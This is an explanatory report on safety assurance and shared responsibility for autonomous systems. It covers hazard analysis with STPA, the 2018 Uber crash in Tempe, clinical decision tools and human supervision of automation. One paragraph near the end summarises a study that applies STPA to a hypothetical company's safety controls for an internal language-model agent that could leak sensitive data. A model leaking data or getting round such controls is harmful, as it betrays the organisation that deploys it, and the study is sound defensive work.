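# Safety assurance and responsibility when humans and autonomous machines share decisions

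## What is being assured, and the people and organisations involved

Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, railways and reactors. It is harder for autonomous systems, which make some decisions without direct human control. Their makers cannot specify in advance everything the systems should do, and decisions a driver or doctor once made now depend on a chain of people and companies who may never meet. The subject therefore covers duty, blame and compensation as well as engineering, and much of its literature is written jointly by engineers, lawyers and philosophers.

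Suppose a hospital doctor is seeing a patient with type 2 diabetes. A program reads the patient's recent test results, rates the risk of a heart attack in the next six months as "low" and recommends leaving the treatment as it is. The doctor has some doubts, but the clinic is busy and the advice is plausible, so the doctor follows it. Four months later the patient has a heart attack.

The case is invented, but most of it is based on a tool that *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2025) analysed during the tool's development. That tool rates the risk and leaves the treatment to the doctor. Many people and organisations were involved. Over many years, staff at many clinics kept the patient records that were used to train the software to sort patients. Commercial vendors and open-source groups wrote the programming tools. The developer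 prepared the data and trained the model. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidelines in the UK, supplied guidance that helped to define high and low risk. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency approves the safety assessments of medical devices. The others involved are the hospital that provided the tool, the doctor, and the patient, whose answers in the consultation also shape the decision.

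The developer, its engineers and its suppliers are together the manufacturer. The hospital is the operator, the organisation that runs the system in service. The doctor is the supervisor, the individual who watches the system, takes over from it or acts on its advice. Engineers call the machine, together with the people, organisations and rules around it, a sociotechnical system.

### From advice to action

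*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) treats autonomy as a range. At the lower end, people hand over some or most of the decision-making, but a person carries out the action. At the upper end, they hand over both the decision and the action. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes DAISY, a prototype for hospital emergency departments that belongs near the lower end. It applies explicit rules that clinicians wrote to a patient's vital signs and symptoms, then suggests diagnoses, investigations and treatments, and the clinician makes the final judgement. DAISY shows that a system can be autonomous in this sense without machine learning. A driverless shuttle in city traffic is near the upper end.

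The usual scale of driving automation for road vehicles has six levels and comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. In the table below, "watching the road" means noticing and responding to objects and events. The fallback is whoever takes over when something fails or the vehicle is about to leave the conditions it can handle.

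| Level | Steering and speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system (one of the two each) | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | Person in the vehicle or at a remote post, on request | Limited conditions |
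| 4: High automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5: Full automation | System | System | System | Anywhere a human could drive |

Level 3 is the awkward level because the person may stop watching the road but must still respond to an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre, and to a transition demand, which is a timed request to take control. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which a person can notice without having monitored it. At Level 4 the person could be asleep, because the vehicle can bring itself to a safe stop.

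The levels describe the role that the design gives to each party, whatever people then do. A driver who stops looking at the road while adaptive cruise control is running is still the driver. The manufacturer decides which level a feature has, and an outsider cannot work it out from observation alone. A company that designates a feature as Level 2 gives a human the job of watching, whether or not people are good at it. SAE International describes its levels as technical, not legal, so courts and legislatures are free to divide the duties differently.

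The scale does not cover the doctor's software, because the standard excludes systems that only inform or warn. But advice can injure a patient just as a steering command can injure a pedestrian, which is a good reason to prefer the wider definition.

### What assurance has to show

A manufacturer or operator usually presents its assurance as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a defined context. The developer of the diabetes tool might claim that its software tests are complete and attach the test report for the regulator to examine. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes a whole-system approach to such arguments. One reason to consider the whole system is that, in the clinic, whether a wrong rating harms anyone depends on what the doctor does with it.

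The argument starts from hazards, which are sources of harm, such as a "low" rating for a patient whose real risk is high. A hazard can arise without any malfunction. Burton and colleagues describe a vision system that gives an object an 83% chance of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, where it rates a road sign as more likely, though a human viewer could hardly tell the two frames apart. ISO 26262, the international functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, so a car whose components all work can still be dangerous in ways the standard does not address.

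The risk from each hazard combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. British safety law requires those in charge to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", meaning they must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. For example, a developer would have to fill gaps in the training records if statistical estimation could do it at modest cost, but probably not if the only way was to re-test every patient in the region. An absolute duty is stricter, because the person who holds it must meet it however much money, time or trouble that takes.

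This rule works best where engineers agree on what good practice is. As Ryan and colleagues observe, engineers mostly do not agree on this for AI, even though one public catalogue lists more than 400 standards. The nuclear industry is one example of the difficulty. At a workshop recorded in the National Engineering Policy Centre's *Autonomous systems* (2023), Andrew White of the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the UK's nuclear safety regulator, explained that his office requires a safety case for conventional software showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. He said the office expects that case to be mainly deterministic, meaning that the same input should give the same output. Developers typically design AI systems without that property. They cannot supply evidence for every possible outcome and know rather little about how the system will fail, so it is hard for them to show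 that they have done everything reasonable to prevent failures.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the measures to reduce it. In the data behind the diabetes tool, Ryan and colleagues found about twenty times as many records from patients in better-off areas as from patients in deprived ones. About 15% of values were missing from the deprived patients' records, against 5% for the others. The developer can estimate the missing values but cannot remove the problem. Poorer patients still face some extra chance of a wrong rating, and a regulator or clinician has to accept that risk knowingly or refuse the tool.

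Another way to reduce risk is to restrict the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The limits of a domain can also depend on how long a condition lasts. A motorway feature that needs visible lane markings may cope with a short faded stretch by following the car ahead and using a digital map, then prompt the person to take over when the markings disappear for longer. Every condition that the manufacturer excludes makes the product less useful. For example, a hospital could choose not to use the diabetes tool for patients with sparse records, but those patients would then lose any benefit it brings.

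### Four senses of responsibility

When the patient's family asks who was responsible, they could mean several things. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the senses of the word, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his list to autonomous systems. The paper starts from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and examines what could make it true.

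Role responsibility covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that a person or organisation has because of the position it holds. Porter and colleagues add that a fairly assigned role should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. For example, expecting a person to take over a moving car instantly is unfair because nobody can do it.

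Causal responsibility means being a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the only or main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory called NESS, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. This means that a set of conditions was together enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without that element. Suppose the "low" rating, the doctor's trust in it and the lack of any other warning were together enough to leave the patient untreated. They would not have been enough without the rating, or without the doctor's trust, so both were causes.

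Legal liability means being bound to pay compensation or face punishment. In negligence, the most common route to compensation in common-law countries, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Porter and colleagues therefore treat causation as a necessary condition of liability. *What's my role?* (2024), an earlier version of Ryan and colleagues' paper, mentions an exception in which an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong without having contributed to the harm.

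Moral responsibility is the most disputed of the four. Porter and colleagues divide it into attributability and accountability. An outcome is attributable to people who caused it voluntarily, could have done otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen it. They are accountable for it, and so deserve resentment or punishment, only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others could expect from them.

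A machine can be responsible only in the sense that it can have tasks and cause outcomes. No legal system treats an AI system as a person, and Porter and colleagues argue that it is not a moral agent either, because it cannot choose to act otherwise.

### Why answerability and not blame

In the 2024 version of their work, Ryan and colleagues defined moral responsibility by whether an actor deserves praise or blame. A year later they replaced this with a definition based on answerability, an idea from the philosopher Angela Smith. People are answerable for something if others can fairly ask them to justify it. Whether blame follows depends on the reasons they give.

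Their practical reason is that talk of blame damages the "just culture" safety engineers try to maintain, in which people report mistakes and worries without fear. An organisation can't fix problems that nobody reports. NHS England has even advised investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause", because people associate it with blame and liability. Their other reason is that some residual risk always remains, so sooner or later there will be an accident for which an engineer did everything that could reasonably be asked. If moral responsibility means deserving blame, then this engineer either deserves blame or has nothing to explain, and neither seems right.

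The change is smaller than it looks, since Porter and colleagues had already said that it is reasonable to ask people for their reasons when an outcome is attributable to them. But answerability applies to more people. Ryan and colleagues require only moral agency and some causal contribution, whereas attributability also required control and foresight. A doctor who could not have known that the rating was wrong is still answerable, though "I could not have known" may be a complete answer. The concept is vague in borderline cases, because Ryan and colleagues leave to future work the criteria for telling an answerable contributor from a mere cause, and do not settle how full a justification one may ask of someone whose contribution was tiny.

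The clinic case shows how widely the four senses can differ. The doctor had a duty of care, the developer had to train and test the model, and the regulator had to review the safety assessment. The clinic staff had to keep records for patient care. Nobody had the job of collecting data to train an AI system, because the developer only found that use for the records afterwards.

The rating and the doctor's decision both helped to cause the outcome. The thin records may have contributed too, but the model is too opaque for anyone to trace one bad prediction to them with certainty, and a single missed blood test would have made almost no difference to the whole data set. This uncertainty makes it harder to sue the developer over the training data, because the claimant must first show that the data caused the harm. The doctor clearly owed the patient a duty and made the final decision, so a negligence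 claim against the doctor depends mainly on whether a reasonable doctor would have followed the advice. The hospital may have to pay as the doctor's employer.

Answerability is shared more widely. The family can fairly ask why the doctor set the doubts aside. They can also ask the developer whether it knew that the ratings were less reliable for patients from deprived areas, and whether it told the hospital. If the developer told the hospital, the doctor had grounds to overrule the program and has more to explain; otherwise, the developer has most of the explaining to do. Everyone may also answer well and nobody deserve the blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Or so many people may have contributed a little that nobody can say who was responsible, which is the problem of many hands.

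### The engineering profession's agenda

*Safety and ethics of autonomous systems* (2020), a briefing from Britain's National Engineering Policy Centre, lists such problems. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which leads the Centre's partnership of 43 professional bodies, summarised them under six headings. The technical heading covers the need for new ways to verify and validate systems, alongside simulation and real-world trials. Professional responsibility requires standards and codes of practice that change as good practice emerges, and regulation requires regulators who can respond quickly and work across sectors. Oversight requires somebody to judge whether a system's benefits justify the uncertainty and risk it creates. Public acceptance means involving people before deployment, and ethics means building collective, open decision-making into the design process.

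Only one of the six is mainly about technique, and it is still open. In 2026, Farrell and colleagues described the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. Participants in the National Engineering Policy Centre's later workshop reported that many regulators still rely on hazard analysis methods that assume predictable behaviour, and that these methods are likely to be wrong in unforeseeable ways for all but the simplest autonomous systems.

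## Finding hazards in the whole system of people, machines and organisations

In a hazard analysis, engineers work out how a system could cause harm. Older methods concentrate on parts that break. Testing is similarly limited because it usually compares a part with its specification, and a system can do harm even when every part meets its specification. John Thomas (2018), an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives the example of the battery fires on the Boeing 787 airliner. One computer monitored the battery bay for smoke and was ready to start fans and open valves to vent it. A separate unit shut down electronics when the battery voltage fell, which makes sense when a battery is failing. But those electronics included the ventilation, so the smoke stayed in the aircraft. Both units worked as specified, and each would have passed a test on its own.

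People and organisations can interact badly in the same way. For example, a manager may make a sensible cost saving that removes something an engineer in another department relies on.

### How everyday pressure moves work towards the limit

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen spent decades studying industrial accidents. His group first designed control systems for hazardous plants, but accident records soon led it to study the plants' operators, then their managers, and finally the law. The resulting paper, *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), divides the control of a hazard into six layers. Governments pass laws, and regulators and industry associations turn them into rules. Each company interprets the rules in its policies, its management makes plans, and its staff act on them. The bottom layer is the work itself, the physical process that can hurt someone.

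Information has to travel back up through logs, incident reports and safety reviews, or the people at the top won't know what is happening at the bottom. Rasmussen complained that a different academic discipline studied each layer, from political science down to mechanical engineering, and hardly anyone studied the connections between layers. The layers also change at different speeds, with technology changing fastest, then management, then legislation.

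One of his examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded lorries and excess passengers had all reduced the ship's stability. Managers had transferred the ferry to Zeebrugge, where the crew had to dock differently because the berth differed from the one at Calais. The crew also worked under time pressure. Several departments and companies made these decisions at different times. Each decision made sense to the people who made it, but none of them could see all the decisions together.

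Rasmussen thought that such accidents follow from how people normally adapt to their work. Any job leaves some freedom in how to do it, and people use that freedom to try small variations. They discover which ways take less effort, while management makes clear which ways cost less. The pressures to save effort and money move practice away from exhaustion and bankruptcy and towards the limit of safe performance. Backup defences make this movement harder to notice, because breaching one of several defences usually has no visible effect. How close a person is to the limit also depends on which defences other people have already weakened.

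This account changes how an investigator should interpret a broken rule. Rasmussen observed that people rarely follow written instructions exactly, even in nuclear power stations, because the instructions cannot anticipate every circumstance. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule by following established practice. He thought this helped explain why accident reviews name human error as a determining factor in 70–80% of cases. If the person who broke the rule had acted differently, something else would probably have triggered the accident later.

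He doubted two common remedies. When designers add a safety margin, people tend to adapt and use it up. Safety campaigns work only while they counteract the pressure to save money and effort. He preferred to make the limit visible to the people working near it and let them practise coping there.

The evidence for this drift comes largely from court reports and investigations, which people read already knowing the outcome. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift in several scenarios. This shows that the account is coherent, but the modellers built the simulation from Rasmussen's description, so it is weak evidence that real organisations behave this way.

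### Safety as a control problem

Rasmussen concluded that managing risk is a control task, like keeping a boiler at the right pressure. Whoever is in control needs a goal, a way to act and information about the current state. He added that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

Nancy Leveson, also at MIT, developed the control view into a working method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA Handbook* describes how the method covers accidents caused by component failures and by unsafe interactions between components, even when no component has failed.

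Its building block is the control loop, described in *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018). A controller, which can be software, a person or an organisation, sends commands called control actions to the process it controls and receives feedback. From the feedback it forms a process model, which is its beliefs about the state of the process and how that state can change. A set of rules called the control algorithm then selects the next action. A driver who wrongly believes the road is clear will keep going, and a regulator who wrongly believes that a company manages its risks will not intervene. According to the slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, accidents often occur when the process model is wrong.

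The analysis has four steps, which Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out:

1. The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with the commands going down and the feedback coming up.
3. They go through every control action and identify the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
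4. They work out scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action could come about.

In this section, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in the environment, as defined in slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering. For example, a car travelling too fast to stop for a person stepping into the road is a hazard that the designers can address. The person is part of the environment, which the designers cannot control.

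In the third step, the analysts consider four ways each control action could be unsafe. The table shows them for a self-driving car's command to brake.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | The car does not brake for a person crossing ahead |
| The controller gives an unsafe command | The car brakes hard for a false alarm with another vehicle close behind |
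| The command comes too early or too late | The car brakes when it can no longer stop in time |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The car releases its brakes before the person has left the lane |

A designer who makes an automated car brake more readily for people will probably also increase unnecessary braking. Uber's engineers faced this trade-off before the crash in Tempe.

### Six seconds in Tempe

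On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 test car with an experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had developed the system and was running the tests, so it was both manufacturer and operator. A supervisor, whom the investigators call the "vehicle operator", sat alone in the driver's seat.

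The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data. The table summarises the record in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go | What happened |
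|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction | Radar detected her |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Nowhere | No response |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere | No response |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere | No response |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | No response |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No response |
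| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path | The system planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | The system recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | An alert sounded and a gradual slowdown began |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | The supervisor turned the wheel |

The problem was in the design. The system detected Herzberg in good time and tracked her until the crash. It reported no sensor or system failure, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have contributed.

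Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the record of where the object had been. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a little history, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It had no option for a pedestrian who intended to cross away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted such a crossing only from her movement, and only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

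Uber had also limited how the car could brake. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second. During that time it could check for a false alarm, or the supervisor could take over, but it did not alert the supervisor. After that, the car would brake to its limit only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

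Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. The worry was reasonable given that its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves in the previous 18 months. In 25 of these, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not say whether sudden braking was the reason. The car missed most of its chance to avoid the crash in the four seconds before the one-second pause, when it was tracking Herzberg but predicting her path wrongly. Under Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, braking from the moment the system recognised the emergency would have reduced the car's speed by only about 8 mph.

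### Everything that was meant to catch the error

The supervisor was the main safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. It named the supervisor's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

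Uber had good reason to expect such lapses. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 supervisors who had broken its phone ban, and dismissed nine of them. Every test car had a camera facing the driver's seat, but managers rarely looked at the recordings unless someone reported a violation. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this supervisor's recordings before the crash. The agency called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails.

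Until the autumn of 2017, a second crew member sat in the front passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the supervisor a tablet that made recording simpler. It also removed the second crew member, which allowed it to run more cars. The supervisor now had to record events as well as watch the road, and recording occasionally meant looking away from it. There was also no longer a colleague in the car to help watch the road, or to notice if the supervisor was watching a television show.

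The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking could have helped too, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. As in the Boeing example, each system could work alone, and the danger arose from combining them. Uber resolved the conflict by disabling Volvo's system, though its own system could not do everything Volvo's could.

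Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its factory system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had designed the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the test car's speed. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, produced better evidence by recreating the crash on a track with a dummy. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority, so the conflict between the two systems could have been resolved earlier.

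Nobody at the Advanced Technologies Group had the job of putting these facts together. The group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was also responsible for the safety manager's duties but had no experience in safety management.

No one outside the company checked either. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, had no safety standards for automated driving systems. It invited developers to publish self-assessments covering 12 topics, but did not require or evaluate them. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted one, although 62 held permits to test in California. Uber submitted its own about eight months after the crash. Arizona required no application for tests with a person in the car, and those tests had to follow only the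 rules for ordinary traffic.

### The method applied to the crash

In an STPA of these tests, the loss would be the death or serious injury of a road user. One hazard would be that the car is heading towards a person and can no longer stop or steer clear. The control structure would run from the state government down to the brakes. The next table gives one unsafe control action for each of Rasmussen's layers, with a scenario that helps explain it.

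| Layer | Controller | Unsafe control action | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Governor of Arizona | Permits testing without instructing the transport department to require applications | The order relies on a person to direct the car if necessary |
| Regulator | NHTSA | Does not require a safety assessment before road tests | Voluntary reports leave it with little information about how companies test |
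| Company | Uber's Advanced Technologies Group | Removes the second crew member while the software still depends on a person in emergencies | The company treats the second job as note-taking, which a tablet can simplify |
| Management | Managers in Tempe | Check the in-car video too late, after someone reports a violation | Nothing routinely tells them whether supervisors are paying attention |
| Staff | Supervisor | Steers 0.02 seconds before impact and brakes 0.7 seconds after it | She is looking at her phone and gets no alert until the last moment |
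| Work | Driving system | Does not brake as Herzberg walks towards its lane | Each new classification erases the evidence that she is moving |

People at almost every layer relied on the layer below. NHTSA left assessment to the companies, Arizona trusted that a person could intervene, and Uber's engineers counted on the supervisor to handle emergencies that their software could not. The supervisor had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, which probably made it easy to rely on the software. Very little feedback reached the higher layers to correct any of these beliefs.

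The analysis turns each unsafe action into a requirement. For example, the software must alert the supervisor as soon as it recognises an emergency, and managers must learn within seconds when a supervisor stops watching the road. Several of Uber's later changes were of this kind. It brought back the second crew member and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a manager when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. It also stopped suppressing emergency braking, kept objects' histories when the software reclassified them, and allowed for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. When Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018, the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. However, Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it had already studied.

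Hindsight makes this analysis easier, because an analyst who knows how someone died can usually find the command that would have prevented it. But Uber already knew that people cross away from crosswalks. Its instructors trained supervisors to watch for them, and supervisors told investigators that they met such people routinely. The company's software, however, had no way to account for them. A diagram that included both the supervisors and the software would have made this mismatch fairly easy to see.

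### Where the pressure came from

STPA can show that removing the second crew member was unsafe, but it is less useful for explaining why a company would want to do it. Carl Macrae, who studies organisational safety at the University of Nottingham, looks for those reasons in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022). He analysed 48 public documents about the crash, including NTSB material, Uber's safety reviews and investigative journalism, and sorted his findings into five sources of risk, which contain 24 more specific patterns.

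Structural risks come from how the parts depend on one another. In Tempe, the car failed to classify Herzberg, so it could not predict her path and therefore could not avoid her early. Organisational risks come from how people arrange and oversee the work, such as the absence of a safety manager. Technological risks come from what the equipment can and cannot do, such as the software repeatedly discarding an object's history.

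Epistemic risks concern what an organisation knows about its own system. According to press reports, several serious near misses, including one in which a car drove on the pavement, waited days for review. An experienced manager had warned that the fleet was producing more incidents than the available staff could analyse. In Rasmussen's terms, this was a poor measuring channel.

Cultural risks come from shared values and habits. Journalists reported that Uber's leaders paid close attention to how many miles the cars drove themselves, and that this contributed to the decision to use one person per car. They also reported that in November 2017 Uber adopted a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and removed emergency braking a few days later. If so, Uber may have removed it partly for passenger comfort, as well as because of the false alarms it described to investigators. The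 two explanations are compatible, since needless sudden braking is both dangerous and unpleasant.

Macrae's account fits Rasmussen's theory well, with competition creating the pressure and safeguards disappearing one at a time. But the most revealing evidence about that pressure comes from journalists, often citing people inside the company, and the NTSB did not explore it. Macrae calls his framework provisional because he derived it from a single crash. It is a useful list of places to look for hazards, but it does not show how common the 24 patterns are elsewhere.

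### The hospital equivalent

Pascale Carayon and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison published the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) model in 2006 to describe the whole system in hospitals. It puts a person at the centre of a work system and considers how that person's tasks, tools, physical surroundings and organisation affect one another. A later version added the external environment, such as regulation and funding. In the model, the work system shapes how care happens, which then affects patients, staff and the organisation.

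The diabetes case from the previous section shows how an investigator might use it. The person is a doctor who doubts a "low" rating. The task is to reach a decision during a short appointment, and the tool is a program that may not show that many of this patient's test results are missing. Interruptions and a badly placed screen could make the record harder to check. The hospital decides how long appointments last and whether a doctor can easily get a second opinion. Outside the hospital, a regulator decides what the developer must disclose about the program's weaknesses. Retraining the doctor would change only one of these elements, and longer appointments or a warning about missing data might do more.

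SEIPS is easier to learn than STPA and gives more attention to working conditions, including their effects on staff. However, two investigators could fill in its headings quite differently, and it does not require them to examine each command for the four kinds of error, as STPA does. A hospital could sensibly use SEIPS to learn how a clinic works in practice, then use STPA to examine the most important decisions.

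### Limits of the approach

STPA does not estimate how likely any scenario is. This makes it harder to apply Britain's "reasonably practicable" rule, which depends on the size of the risk, and to decide which findings to spend money on first. The Finnish research centre VTT therefore treats ranking the results as an extension to the basic method. The argument for leaving likelihood out is that engineers can count how often a valve sticks but have no comparable data for a design mistake in new software. Uber could have recognised that a lone supervisor might watch television while the software misread a pedestrian, and that nothing else would stop the car, even though it could not have calculated the chance of this happening.

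The number of scenarios can also become unmanageable. A modest control structure with 20 control actions produces 80 combinations with the four kinds of error, before analysts consider circumstances or causes. They can spend months on the list and still miss something important. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly because newcomers get stuck at this step and partly to help reviewers find gaps. An earlier tutorial by Thomas (2024), *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, describes eight years of testing, with nuclear power among the examples, but advises that people need practice with a qualified instructor. The quality of an analysis therefore depends a good deal on the analyst.

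Analysts also have to decide where the system ends. In Tempe, the central reservation beside the crash site had a brick feature that looked like a footpath, although signs prohibited pedestrians from crossing there. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks. An analysis that covered only the car, the supervisor and Uber would have missed the bricks. Including the city might have brought them to light, but the analysis would have been larger and slower, and Uber had no power over the city's landscaping. The choice of boundary also affects who appears responsible, because analysts cannot assign an unsafe control action to an organisation they have left out of the diagram.

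Advocates of STPA say that it finds what older methods find and more. INCOSE's slides illustrate this with a small circle of traditional results inside a larger one. *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) supports part of the claim. It compares the findings on Tempe with a bow-tie analysis, which diagrams the causes of a dangerous event, its consequences and the barriers in between. It concludes that the bow-tie would have missed several roles and causes, because such methods concentrate on technical failures and rarely cover the people whose decisions lie behind them. That is a good reason to include organisations in the analysis, but the paper did not test STPA, so it does not show that STPA would have found everything.

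Sulaman, Beer and colleagues directly compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each component could fail and trace the consequences. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2019), they applied both methods to a system that helps cars avoid forward collisions and got broadly similar results. This is only one case study, but it suggests that a team should be cautious about dropping its older methods.

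Researchers have also begun to apply STPA to AI systems that are purely software. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius analysed a published safety argument for a hypothetical AI company that uses a language-model agent internally and wants to stop it from leaking sensitive data. He listed unsafe control actions and developed scenarios for some of them. He found that the method could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss, and suggested using it alongside tests of what a model can do. Because the company was hypothetical, nobody could check the scenarios against real incidents.

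## What happens when a person supervises a machine or acts on its advice

Uber's last safeguard in Tempe was a person who was supposed to watch the road. Many other autonomous systems depend on someone to catch their errors. Whether that works depends on the person's role, and four arrangements are common.

| Arrangement | What the person must notice | What they must understand | What they must do | Time available | How it usually fails |
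|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching and intervening, as in a test car | A fault that the machine may not signal | What the machine is about to do | Override it | Often a few seconds | Attention drifts because faults are rare |
| Taking over on request, as in a Level 3 car | The transition demand | Traffic they have not been watching | Drive | Several seconds | They take the wheel before they understand the scene |
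| Deciding on advice, as with the diabetes tool | Signs that the advice is wrong | The case, well enough to form their own view | Accept, change or reject the advice | Minutes, in a busy clinic | They agree with wrong advice |
| Assisting remotely, as with a robotaxi | The detail that the car's query concerns | A scene they have only just joined | Answer, or suggest a path | Seconds | They answer wrongly, or too many cars need help at once |

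### Why automation makes the remaining work harder

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals mainly with industrial plants. Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they can automate only what they know how to specify. The operator keeps whatever was too difficult or unusual to automate, which usually means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

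Taking over from a machine is harder for people who rarely do it, because their manual skills deteriorate and they are slower to recall what they know. An operator also needs a sense of what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

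Monitoring is also hard because people struggle to stay attentive. Laboratory studies have found that even motivated people start missing things after about half an hour of watching a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If the machine decides faster and uses more information than a person can, the operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results look plausible.

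Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because operators get so little practice on the job. She also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, which their successors would not have done.

Automation may still make a system safer overall, because a machine that rarely fails may do less harm than a person would, even with a poor supervisor. Bainbridge's argument is that the supervisor is likely to contribute less than the designer expects.

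### Complacency and bias

Psychologists distinguish two ways people rely on machines too much. With automation complacency, as in Tempe, people check a machine too little and miss faults they would have caught if they were doing the task themselves. With automation bias, people use a machine's output instead of looking at the evidence. They may overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning, or follow wrong advice even when other information contradicts it.

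Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured complacency in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges for faults, and they had to catch any it missed. They caught about 33% of these missed faults when the system's reliability was constant, and about 82% when its reliability alternated between high and low. Volunteers whose only task was monitoring the gauges caught nearly all of them.

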